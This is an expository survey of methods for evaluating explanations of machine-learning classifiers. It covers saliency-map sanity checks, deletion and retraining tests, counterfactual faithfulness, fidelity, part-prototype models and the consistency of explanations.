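An explanation is correct if it is true of the classifier *f*, even if *f* is wrong about the world. If a classifier recognises ducks by the water, for example, a heatmap that highlights the pond is correct. Nauta and colleagues summarise the key idea as "nothing but the truth". Matching the model's outputs, which is called fidelity, is not enough for correctness, because a short list of rules may give the same answer as *f* for every applicant while *f* reaches those answers in a different way.

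Researchers can't look up why a neural network produced an output, so they test an explanation's correctness indirectly. They change the model, the explanation or the input, and check whether the effect is what they would expect if the explanation were correct.

### Randomising the model

If a heatmap depends on what a network has learned, it should change when the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, comparing the heatmaps before and after. In one version, they started at the layer nearest the output and worked down until they had randomised every layer. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained.

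A linear model shows why the test makes sense. The gradient measures how much the output responds to a small change in each feature. For *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, it is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), so a gradient explanation changes whenever the weights do.

Heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. Grad-CAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to mark broad regions. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap no matter how much of the network was randomized. Its heatmaps and those of a variant, Guided Grad-CAM, were also the most similar to the output of an edge detector.

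Two other methods gave a mixed result. Gradient × Input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and Integrated Gradients does something similar with gradients collected between a blank image and the real one. With both, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, were scrambled almost as soon as randomization began. Whether these methods pass depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs or uses only the size of the values.

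If a heatmap stays the same when the trained network is replaced with a completely random one, it can't help anyone find a fault in the trained network. A change in the heatmap proves much less, because even a method that turned the network's weights into a meaningless pattern would produce a new pattern for new weights. Nauta and colleagues therefore call this randomisation test necessary but not sufficient. They recommend several randomisations, since two heatmaps can be alike by accident.

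Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to using the randomization test to rank methods. One problem is that researchers often compare heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which depends on how far two heatmaps rise and fall together from pixel to pixel. Two patches of unrelated noise don't vary together, so they score as very different, which counts as a success in the test. A method with noisy heatmaps can therefore rank above one with clean heatmaps without being truer of the model.

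The other problem is that a correct heatmap should sometimes stay partly the same after a network's upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whether they are trained or random, so a correct heatmap leaves the lake blank in both cases. Binder and colleagues saw this when they randomised a network's upper layers. The lake, skin and grass stayed irrelevant, while a fish's outline and the details of a face stayed relevant. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer left many class scores close to their original values.

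This is a good defence of heatmaps that change only a little when the lower layers are intact, but a weaker one of Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps stayed much the same even after every layer was randomised. Even so, Guided Backpropagation clearly outperformed three gradient methods when Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image and tracked the classifier's output, so the two kinds of test give conflicting results for it.

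The test's result also depends on the images. If a bird is the only object in a photograph, the heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both mark the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because its heatmaps for the trained network marked the object that determined the label and differed from those for a random network.

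### Randomising the explanation and using a transparent model

When the explanation is part of the model's own computation, a researcher can randomise it directly. For example, some text classifiers compute attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the next step, and developers often present these weights as the explanation. To test them, a researcher shuffles the weights and runs the classifier again. If a film review with most of its weight on "dull" is still classified as negative after the shuffle, the weight on "dull" did not determine the classification. If the classification changes, the weights do affect the output, but this doesn't show that they mean what a reader assumes, because by that stage the network's representation of "dull" may include information from the words around it.

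Another approach is to explain a model that needs no explaining. The researcher applies the method to a transparent model as if it were a black box and compares the result with the model's known workings. Take the bank's formula from before:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 1.5

A method that assigns importance to the applicant's address is wrong, because the formula doesn't use the address. The correct numbers for the other two features depend on what the applicant is compared with. For an applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment, income contributes +1.5 compared with an income of zero, but −0.5 compared with an average income of 40. Both numbers are true of the formula, so a researcher has to choose the comparison before marking either one as wrong.

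Failing on a model this simple is strong evidence against a method, but passing is only weak evidence that the method works on a neural network, where features interact through many layers. Researchers can make the test more realistic by training a black box on synthetic data in which only one feature distinguishes the classes, but they then have to assume that the model learned to use that feature.

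### Deleting features

Most tests of correctness change the input and keep the model fixed. In single deletion, the researcher removes one feature and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation is correct, removing the feature with the highest importance causes the largest change, and a feature with no effect on the output has an importance of zero.

A model needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing it. In the loan example, replacing the applicant's income with the average of 40 raises the score from −0.8 to −0.3, but replacing it with zero lowers the score to −2.3. An explanation that treats income as a reason for the refusal therefore passes if the replacement is the average and fails if it is zero.

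Deleting one feature at a time also misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier labels an image "duck" whenever it detects either water or a beak. If an image contains both, deleting either one alone doesn't change the label. The test therefore gives both an importance of zero, even though they are the only features the classifier uses.

Incremental deletion avoids this by removing features one after another, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. Plotting the classifier's output against the share of the input deleted gives a curve, which should fall steeply at first if the ranking is correct.

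Suppose a picture of a duck has four regions, and the classifier's probability for "duck" is the sum of their contributions: 0.5 from the pond, 0.3 from the beak, 0.1 from the wing and 0 from the sky. One heatmap ranks the pond first, and another ranks the parts of the bird first and the pond last. The table shows the probability after each deletion and the average over all possible deletion orders, which is the result expected from random deletion.

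| Order of deletion | None | One | Two | Three | All | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond, beak, wing, sky | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Beak, wing, sky, pond | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Random (average) | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.45 |

A smaller area is better. The heatmap that most people would prefer does worse than chance, because the region that the classifier uses most comes last in its ranking. Without the random row, a reader might take the first drop, from 0.90 to 0.60, as a sign that the heatmap works.

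Nauta and colleagues point out that the area is informative only if a few features account for most of the importance. If each of the four regions contributed 0.225, every order would produce the random curve, so even a perfectly correct explanation could not score better than a random order.

Some researchers delete the least important features first, so a larger area under the curve is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) deletes 90% of the pixels this way in 128 steps, replacing each with an average colour.

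### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion is that it produces inputs unlike anything the model was trained on, such as a photograph full of grey holes. If the classifier's answer changes, the missing pixels may have mattered, or the holes themselves may have caused the change.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their network was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image. They then trained a new network of the same design on images altered in the same way, and it was 63.53% accurate. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the first network had failed because it had never seen such images.

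The effect also appears with smaller deletions. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) deleted or blurred randomly chosen pixels but left most of the picture visible, and the classifiers still changed their answers. In other examples, deletion led to answers such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "fountain". In many comparisons, the usual deletion tests barely distinguished real heatmaps from random ones.

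#### Retraining

Hooker and colleagues propose to retrain the model after each deletion. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, from 10% to 90%, with an average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each method and share.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the explanation method.

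They first tried it on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone and the informative ones began to be removed.

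On three large sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat it. Both compute many heatmaps from noisy copies of an image; SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

The objection to retraining is that it tests a different model. Suppose the original classifier recognises ducks by the water, and a correct heatmap marks the water. After the researcher deletes the water from every training picture, the new network learns to recognise ducks by their beaks and is just as accurate, so the correct heatmap gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations did not come from the retrained model. They argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. They also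 argue that testing many levels of deletion reveals duplicated information, because accuracy drops suddenly once the last copy is gone.

A fall in accuracy shows that the pixels were informative about the label, but not that *f* used them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) illustrates this with a small example. An input consists of two coin tosses, and its label is the result of the first. An explanation method marks one of the two as important, depending on the model. Replacing the method's output with a rule that always marks the first toss gives a perfect score, because deleting that toss always removes the information about the label. Yet the rule contains no information about the model.

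Something similar happens with photographs. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the classifier, because the blur has no access to it. But when Song and colleagues blurred heatmaps before running ROAR, the average retrained accuracy fell in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement. The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. On the CUB bird photographs, retrained networks were 71% accurate when half of the pixels were missing at random, but only 28% accurate when the missing half was a single random rectangle. Networks can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two winning methods tended to delete whole objects, so those methods may owe part of their lead to the shape of their heatmaps.

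The retrained network can also use the shape of the removed region. If the removed pixels leave a duck-shaped hole, the network can still classify the picture as a duck. According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), this leak was the reason for a later test called ROAD, which keeps the original model and fills each hole with estimated values. Blurred heatmaps kept their advantage under ROAD, where Song and colleagues found that blurring improved scores in 78 of 81 comparisons.

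#### Filling the gap with a generated picture

A generative model can fill the hole realistically. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) used a model to fill in regions from the rest of the picture, and searched for the regions whose replacement changed the classifier's decision most. They did this to produce heatmaps, but the same method can also test heatmaps, using the original classifier and avoiding grey holes. However, a good generative model may put back what the researcher took out. If it learned from pictures of ducks on ponds, it will probably fill the space around a duck with water. Replacing the pond will then seem to have no effect, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted it will look wrong.

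Cohen and colleagues avoid this by choosing a specific target class, the classifier's second choice for the image. They use the image generator Stable Diffusion to repaint the highest-ranked 10% to 50% of the image as that class. The explanation method scores only if the classifier switches to the target class, and scores higher if the heatmap for that class lies in the repainted area or in places that already supported the class.

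On three convolutional networks, SmoothGrad ranked first in the older deletion tests, but Grad-CAM or FullGrad did best in the new one. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had scored well because its heatmaps are scattered, so deleting the pixels they highlight leaves scattered holes that confuse the network.

However, the new score depends on the generator. Cohen and colleagues had to leave out classes that Stable Diffusion generates badly, and they stopped at 50% because beyond that it often just adds a second object to the picture. A new object can change the classifier's answer even if the pixels it replaced played no part in the original answer. They also report that their ranking agrees better with people's preferences, but that is evidence of coherence. A heatmap of the pond would score poorly on coherence even if it were correct.

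Every way of deleting features affects the test's result, so a method has much better support if it beats a random ranking with several kinds of replacement values than if it does so with only one.

### What more a correct counterfactual could be

A counterfactual can be tested directly on the classifier. "With an income of €33,000, the classifier would have granted the loan" is a statement about *f* at one point, and running *f* at that point shows whether it is true. A valid counterfactual passes this test without any approximation, but it may still not be fully correct as an explanation.

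Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, disagree. They trained a simple network on handwritten digits and used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. The basic search of Wachter and colleagues returned a picture almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A second method, which looks for inputs that the classifier labels with confidence, returned something like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, which searches using a generative model, returned a much more convincing 7. The network gave all three pictures a very high probability of being a 7, so we can't use validity to tell which of them best describes what the network has learned.

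Their answer is that a faithful counterfactual should be typical of what the classifier itself associates with the target class. To find out what that is, they treat the classifier as if it could generate images. They define the energy of an input as the negative of its score for the target class *y*′, so inputs that the classifier strongly assigns to that class have low energy. Starting from random values, they move the input towards lower energy in small steps and add a little random noise at each step. After many steps and many starts, they have a set of samples *x̂*₁, …, *x̂*ₙ that stands for the classifier's own idea of the class. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from them:

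unfaithfulness(*x*′) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *d*(*x*′, *x̂*ᵢ)

They measure implausibility with the same formula, but replace the samples with real examples of the target class. The two criteria agree only when the classifier has learned what the class looks like. For the duck classifier that relies on water, a picture of a chicken on a pond could be a faithful counterfactual for "duck", but it would not be plausible, because it contains no duck. A method that requires plausibility would add a duck as well as the water, and the viewer would conclude that the classifier recognises birds.

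Altmeyer and colleagues base their own method, ECCCo, on this. It adds the energy of *x*′ to the usual search, along with a penalty for inputs that the classifier cannot confidently assign to a single class. It uses no generative model, so the classifier limits how plausible the result can be.

The criterion can count a noisy counterfactual as faithful, because a network trained to tell digits apart doesn't need to learn what a whole 7 looks like, and its samples may look like noise. A developer can learn about the network from such a counterfactual, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know what to change. Average distance is also a rough measure of how typical a counterfactual is. If the samples form two tight groups of equal size, a point halfway between them has the same average distance to the samples as a point inside one group, even though the classifier may never produce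 anything like the halfway point.

The criterion also measures something other than truth, since all three altered 9s support true statements about the network. Whether the criterion matters depends on what a person infers. An applicant who wants to know whether one particular change would have reversed the decision needs only a valid counterfactual, but someone who uses a counterfactual to learn how the classifier generally recognises a class also needs it to be typical. Bender and colleagues had a similar aim when they checked whether a counterfactual also worked on a retrained copy of the classifier.

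Altmeyer (2026) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourse for Trustworthy AI*, that a narrow focus on plausibility can lead people to trust systems that don't deserve it. He proposes using faithful counterfactuals during training so that the classifier itself learns to produce plausible ones, and better counterfactual images then reflect an improvement in the model.

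### Testing "explainable by design"

A part-prototype model easily passes the randomisation test for built-in explanations, because its similarity scores determine the class and shuffling them changes the output. The argument for explanation by design also assumes that the picture shows the region that produced the score, and that a high score means a resemblance people would recognise. Both assumptions still need testing.

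Nauta and Seifert recommend testing whether the regions ProtoPNet highlights in an image contain the pixels that affected its similarity scores. ProtoPNet enlarges a 7 by 7 grid of similarities to fit an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell becomes a square 32 pixels wide. Pixels well outside that square can also affect the cell's value, because the network computes it through many layers, each of which mixes neighbouring locations. The enlargement does not account for this mixing.

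Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, instead trace the similarity score back through the network. Their method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), divides the score among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. If a unit's total of 10 came from inputs of 8 and 2, the first input receives 80% of that unit's share of the score and the second 20%.

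Gautam and colleagues compared the enlarged grid with PRP on a ProtoPNet that had learned to recognise horses from photographs with a photographer's watermark in the corner. For one horse prototype, the enlarged grid highlighted the lower left of the image, which contained both grass and the watermark, so a viewer couldn't tell which mattered. PRP put most of the relevance on the watermark's text. On a new test image, the enlarged grid spread over most of the picture, while PRP again highlighted the watermark. They also found that most of the prototypes had picked up such artefacts to some degree, so a developer can't remove the problem by deleting one prototype.

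Nauta and Seifert report two quantitative experiments that support PRP. Gautam and colleagues started from a random image and added the pixels most relevant to a prototype. The similarity score rose faster when they used PRP to choose the pixels than when they used the enlarged grid. Xu-Darme and colleagues ran the opposite test, deleting pixels from images given to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, and the score fell more steeply with PRP. It fell more slowly for ProtoTree than for ProtoPNet, perhaps because ProtoTree's classes share prototypes and so depend less on small details.

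These results show that PRP locates the relevant pixels better than enlargement does, but not that it locates them exactly. They also come from deletion and addition tests, which have the same problem of unnatural inputs. When the explanation uses prototypes, the test also has to remove every region that matches the prototype well. In Nauta and Seifert's example of a car, covering one tyre hardly changes the score, because the tyre prototype still matches another tyre.

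Another way to check the picture is to leave the highlighted patch alone and change the rest of the image. If the similarity score changes a lot, or the highlight moves, the patch did not contain everything that the model compared. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) reports that Sacha and colleagues have used adversarial examples to evaluate this kind of spatial misalignment. Such an experiment is harder on the model than ordinary use because it searches for the most damaging changes, but it is still a fair test of the claim that the score comes from the patch.

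Even a perfectly placed highlight doesn't show what the similarity means. Baniecki and Biecek produced a part-prototype model that identifies bird species with 85% accuracy, although its prototypes are parts of cars. Its explanations match regions of a bird to pieces of a car, and the scores still add up to the right species. A model can therefore have high accuracy and a transparent final step even when its prototypes make no sense to a person.

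Defenders of part-prototype models can reasonably reply that Baniecki and Biecek assumed full access to the model and its data, and altered the model on purpose. In an ordinary ProtoPNet, each prototype comes from a training image of its own class, and a developer can check its source. Anyone who sees car parts in a bird classifier's explanation also knows that something is wrong, whereas a heatmap drawn over the bird would not reveal the problem.

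This reply answers the suggestion that honestly trained models are full of absurd prototypes, which the experiment doesn't support. But it doesn't show that the design guarantees a meaningful explanation. The backbone that made a wing similar to a piece of a car also determines which wings are similar to one another, and a viewer who sees two wings side by side has no reason to be suspicious. Baniecki and Biecek add that even car parts may be hard to spot when the explanation shows only small patches.

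## Completeness: how much of the model the explanation covers

A correct explanation can leave out most of what the classifier does. "Your missed payment counted against you" is true of the bank's formula, but an applicant can't tell from it how the formula works or whether the bank will approve her next application. Nauta and colleagues distinguish these two gaps. Reasoning-completeness is how much of the model's inner workings the explanation describes, and output-completeness is how well the explanation allows someone to recover the model's output.

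A printout of every weight and calculation in a neural network is fully reasoning-complete. In principle it is also output-complete, since a reader could compute any output from it, but nobody will do that with millions of weights. A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, trained to give the same outputs as *f*. It may reproduce nearly all of those outputs without describing how *f* reaches them.

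Designers largely determine reasoning-completeness when they choose the type of explanation, such as a heatmap or a list of rules, so researchers tend to discuss it rather than measure it. Most measurements are of output-completeness.

### Keeping or deleting what the explanation marks

Let *E* be the features that an explanation marks as important. In the preservation check, a researcher deletes everything except *E* and runs the classifier again. In the deletion check, the researcher deletes *E* instead.

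- Preservation: *f*(*x* with only *E*) = *f*(*x*)
- Deletion: *f*(*x* without *E*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Each check corresponds to one point on the incremental deletion curve. In the earlier duck picture, the pond contributes 0.5 to the probability of "duck", the beak 0.3, the wing 0.1 and the sky nothing. Suppose the classifier answers "duck" when the probability is above 0.5.

| Marked features | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Preservation | Deletion |
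|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond and beak | 0.8 | 0.1 | pass | pass |
| Beak | 0.3 | 0.6 | fail | fail |
| Whole picture | 0.9 | 0 | pass | pass |

A heatmap that marks the whole picture passes both checks, so a pass means little unless the explanation is also short.

The preservation check tests whether the marked features are sufficient for the decision, and the deletion check tests whether they are necessary, so the two can disagree. For the classifier that labels a picture "duck" if it contains either water or a beak, the water in a picture with both passes the preservation check but fails the deletion check. If a classifier requires both, the water fails preservation but passes deletion. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* develops measures of sufficiency and necessity for any set of features, within a framework that covers feature importance, rules and counterfactuals.

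Both checks feed the classifier unnatural inputs, so Nauta and colleagues advise counting only changes that clearly differ from the effect of random deletions. Dasgupta and colleagues avoid deletion by comparing inputs that have matching explanations, according to a catalogue of measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. If the explanation for two pictures is "pond and beak" but the classifier labels one "duck" and the other "chicken", the explanation isn't sufficient.

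### Fidelity and coverage

When an explanation makes predictions of its own, as a surrogate does, researchers can compare them with the model's. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two agree:

fidelity = (number of inputs with *e*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)) / (number of inputs)

Coverage is the share of inputs to which the explanation applies. A surrogate tree applies to every input, but a list of rules may not cover them all.

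The table compares two explanations of the bank's formula, score = 0.05 × income − 0.8 × missed payments − 1.5. The surrogate grants a loan if income is at least 46. The rule list refuses a loan if income is below 30, and grants one if income is at least 46 with no more than one missed payment.

| Income | Missed payments | Bank | Surrogate | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
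| 30 | 1 | refuse | refuse | no rule |
| 35 | 0 | grant | refuse | no rule |
| 50 | 1 | grant | grant | grant |
| 50 | 2 | refuse | grant | no rule |

The surrogate covers all five applicants but has a fidelity of only 60%. The rule list covers 40% of them and agrees with the bank on all of those.

Some researchers compare accuracy instead, but this can hide disagreements. If a model is wrong about 10 applicants out of 100 and its surrogate is wrong about a different 10, both are 90% accurate, yet they agree on only 80.

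### Why high fidelity does not establish correctness

Nauta and colleagues warn that fidelity is not correctness, and cite a proof from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020). The proof shows that for any classifier in a very broad class, and almost any choice of heatmaps, a second classifier exists that gives the same outputs on all real data but has the chosen heatmaps.

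In their loan example, a bank scores applicants with 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, so the formula discriminates heavily against women. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant. The bank can therefore add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. A gradient explanation of this formula lists these weights, so gender now looks negligible.

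The general proof relies on the same kind of slack. Real photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible pixel arrangements. If real data vary in only *d* directions out of *D*, the model's outputs on real data fix its gradient in those *d* directions and leave the others free. Someone who wants a particular heatmap can set the gradient in the free directions to match it. With suitably scaled values, the mean squared difference between the resulting heatmap and the desired one is at most *d*/*D*, which is very small for images.

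Anders and colleagues also did this in practice by training neural networks to imitate ordinary image classifiers while producing heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the heatmaps had a structural similarity of around 0.8 to the target, where 1 means identical.

The proof covers only gradients and some closely related methods, and the two classifiers agree only on real data. A counterfactual that stays within real data can still expose the bank's use of gender. For example, changing only an applicant's gender from −1 to 1 produces a realistic applicant and raises the score by 1.8 under both formulas. Anders and colleagues propose a similar repair for heatmaps, removing the part of the gradient that points away from real data. Both formulas then get the same explanation, about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax. The directions of real data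 are much harder to estimate for photographs, and estimating them on CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

### What one counterfactual leaves out

A single counterfactual gives the classifier's output at one point. The applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment learns that an income of 46 would have sufficed. If she misses another payment before she reapplies, that figure will mislead her, because she will then need 62:

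0.05 × 62 − 0.8 × 2 − 1.5 = 0

A longer answer, "an income of 46 with one missed payment", satisfies Amgoud and Cooper's Strong Validity axiom. It prevents the mistake but leaves out what she would need with two missed payments.

Several diverse counterfactuals reveal more of the model. Suppose she also learns that her income of 30 would have been enough with no missed payments. If she knows that the boundary is a straight line, she can work out that each missed payment adds 16 to the income she needs, which gives 62 for two. But she can't learn from the counterfactuals that the line is straight. Even if the boundary is flat, determining it takes as many well-chosen points as there are features, so 20 counterfactuals for a model with 20 features. No fixed number is enough to determine the curved boundary of a neural network.

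In this case the rule "you need an income of 30, plus 16 for each missed payment" is shorter and more complete, but a neural network may have no rule that short.

Choosing a better counterfactual can increase coverage with less effort than adding more counterfactuals. Lim and colleagues ranked the counterfactuals available for each case in 12 datasets, and the top-ranked one could explain a broader range of cases than a randomly chosen minimal counterfactual.

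### Soundness and completeness as formal properties

Singh, Cyras and colleagues (2025), in *Correct Explanations and How to Define Them*, use "completeness" in another sense. They define soundness and completeness for feature importance, counterfactuals and rules, and give ways to measure both. An explanation method is sound if the model behaves as the explanations describe, and complete if there are explanations for the model's outputs on any input. They treat both properties as parts of correctness, but only for the model's inputs and outputs, so neither requires a description of the model's reasoning.

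For counterfactuals, soundness in this sense is close to validity, and completeness is close to the axiom that every input gets an explanation. A bank that gave every refused applicant one valid counterfactual would do well on both. It would tell the applicant with one missed payment "46" and another with two "62", but neither would learn the rule that connects the figures.

Counterfactual methods can fail to find a valid counterfactual for many inputs. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, ran the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise on three tabular datasets. It found valid counterfactuals for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms (46%), 211 of 423 people in an obesity dataset (50%) and 25 of 60 patients in a heart disease dataset (42%).

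### Scoring a counterfactual by feature importance

Liedeker and colleagues also compute a completeness score for each counterfactual, based on how much of the model's feature importance its changes cover. The importance values come from SHAP, a method that takes the gap between the model's output for one input and its average output, and divides it among the features. Let φᵢ be the share of feature *i*, *C* the set of features that the counterfactual changes, and *T* the *k* features with the largest shares, ignoring signs. Then

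completeness = (sum of |φᵢ| over features in both *C* and *T*) / (sum of |φᵢ| over features in *T*)

Liedeker and colleagues set *k* to 5. The loan formula has only two features, so *T* contains both. If the average applicant has an income of 40 and 0.5 missed payments, the shares for our applicant are −0.5 for income and −0.4 for missed payments. Raising her income to 46 gives a score of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Removing the missed payment gives 0.44, and making both changes gives 1.

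The score assumes that the SHAP values are correct, so it checks one explanation against another that may itself be wrong. It also assumes that a good counterfactual changes the features that moved the output away from its average. For example, the bank also refuses an applicant with an income of exactly 40 and one missed payment. An income of 46 would get her the loan, but this valid counterfactual has a completeness of 0 because her current income is average and so its share is zero.

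The size of a change doesn't affect the score either, since any change to a feature adds that feature's full share to the score. Changing every feature always gives a perfect score, so the measure favors the long explanations that sparsity is meant to prevent.

### Are part-prototype models complete by design?

Nauta and Seifert argue that part-prototype models are output-complete by design, because the explanation is the model's own calculation. The full list of similarity scores and weights always determines the class, but a ProtoPNet trained on CUB has 2,000 prototypes, and its usual explanation shows only the few with the highest similarity.

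In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) use an example with two penguin species and five prototypes to show what can go wrong.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, first photograph | Similarity, second photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
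| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first photograph scores 47 for emperor and 115 for royal, and the second scores 137 for emperor and 115 for royal. If the explanation shows only the strongest prototype, it shows the same royal beak, with a similarity of 8, for both photographs, although the model puts them in different classes.

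Soria and colleagues find how many prototypes are enough to guarantee the prediction by listing them in descending order of similarity. Each unlisted prototype must therefore have a similarity between 0 and that of the last one listed. After each addition, they give the unlisted prototypes the values in that range that most favour the other class, and they stop when the predicted class still wins.

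For the first photograph, if the explanation includes only the royal beak, emperor could still score 216 against 120 for royal. Adding the neck patch limits the other prototypes to 3, and royal then wins even in the worst case, by 95 to 81. The neck patch is evidence for emperor, but the guarantee depends on it because it limits how strong the remaining evidence for emperor can be.

On real data the lists were much longer. A decision took an average of 25 prototypes on car models, 78 on pets and 239 on CUB. The average was below ten only on MNIST. On CUB, wrong decisions took more prototypes than right ones, 352 compared with 217.

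These figures overstate what a reader needs in practice, because the worst case may combine similarities that no photograph could produce, such as hundreds of unlisted prototypes that all match as well as the last one listed. A list with the guarantee is enough to determine the class, but a top-ten list without it may also be enough for real photographs.

The model's design also makes a large difference. In *Beyond L₂*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to several designs trained on CUB and found averages of 314 prototypes for ProtoPNet, 67 for ProtoPool and 18 for PIP-Net, though PIP-Net's figure varied widely between images. PIP-Net has few non-zero weights and no negative ones, so most prototypes can't affect a given class.

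Using fewer prototypes can also make an explanation less informative without lowering its formal completeness. If a classifier uses one prototype for both a sun and a dog, the similarity score for that prototype could be enough to recover every decision. But a person who has seen the prototype illustrated only by a sun would expect the classifier to put a picture of a dog in the other class. Separate prototypes for the sun and the dog double the length of the explanation but let the person predict both cases. The two explanations would be equally complete for a computer that reads only the similarity scores.

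## Consistency and continuity: whether explanations stay the same when they should

Consistency concerns explanations of a single input, produced more than once or for more than one model. A bank's explanations lack consistency if it explains the same refusal twice and gives two different reasons. Continuity concerns explanations of neighbouring inputs for the same model, and is missing if the bank gives very different reasons to two almost identical applicants. All of these explanations may be correct, so tests of correctness don't reveal either problem.

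In work on part-prototype models, "consistency" can mean something else. Huang and colleagues give a prototype a high consistency score if it matches the same object part, such as the beak, in different photographs. That is closer to purity, and a model could score perfectly and still learn different prototypes each time it is retrained. Their stability score does measure a kind of continuity, because it checks whether a prototype stays on the same part after noise is added to the picture.

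### Repeated runs and equivalent models

An explanation method is deterministic if it always gives the same explanation for the same input and model. Many counterfactual searches are not, because they start from random points. Suppose an applicant in the loan example has an income of 36 and one missed payment, and the spread of incomes is 10. Raising her income to 46 and removing the missed payment are both changes of distance 1.0, so a random search may return either. Fixing the random numbers makes every run return the same answer, but the choice between the two is still arbitrary. Showing her both would be more informative.

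Determinism is usually a design choice, and Nauta and colleagues found that researchers discuss it rather than measure it. A trained part-prototype model has no built-in randomness, so identical images should get identical explanations. But randomness in training, from the initial weights, the order of the images and even the hardware, can affect which prototypes the model learns. Nauta and Seifert say careful programming can remove most of this variation, though it may take much more computing time.

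Implementation invariance, a stricter requirement, holds if two models that give the same output for every input also get the same explanation. Suppose one version of the bank's software calculates 0.05 × income, and another adds 0.02 × income to 0.03 × income. A method that reports the largest weight attached to each feature would give income an importance of 0.05 in the first version and 0.03 in the second, although both give the same output for every applicant. An exact counterfactual search meets the requirement because its result depends only on the model's inputs and outputs.

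Proving that two neural networks agree on every input is hard, so researchers test the requirement on models that behave similarly. Tseng and colleagues, whom Nauta and colleagues cite, trained a model from several random starts and measured how much the important features overlapped. But models that agree on all the test data may still differ on other inputs, as the bank's two formulas did in the gender and tax example.

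Whether two equally accurate models should have the same explanation depends on whether it describes the steps a model takes or how its output changes with the input. Suppose one duck classifier relies on water, another relies on beaks, and both label every test picture correctly. Descriptions of their steps should differ because they use different features. Their counterfactuals should differ too, because removing the water would change only one classifier's answer. The two kinds of explanation conflict only if two models give the same output for every possible input but compute it by different steps. Those models should have the same counterfactuals but different descriptions of their steps.

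Atanasova and colleagues, also cited by Nauta and colleagues, expect models trained from different random starts to have the same explanations only if the models follow the same reasoning path. Researchers can rarely check whether they do, so a low overlap between the explanations of retrained models is weak evidence against the explanation method.

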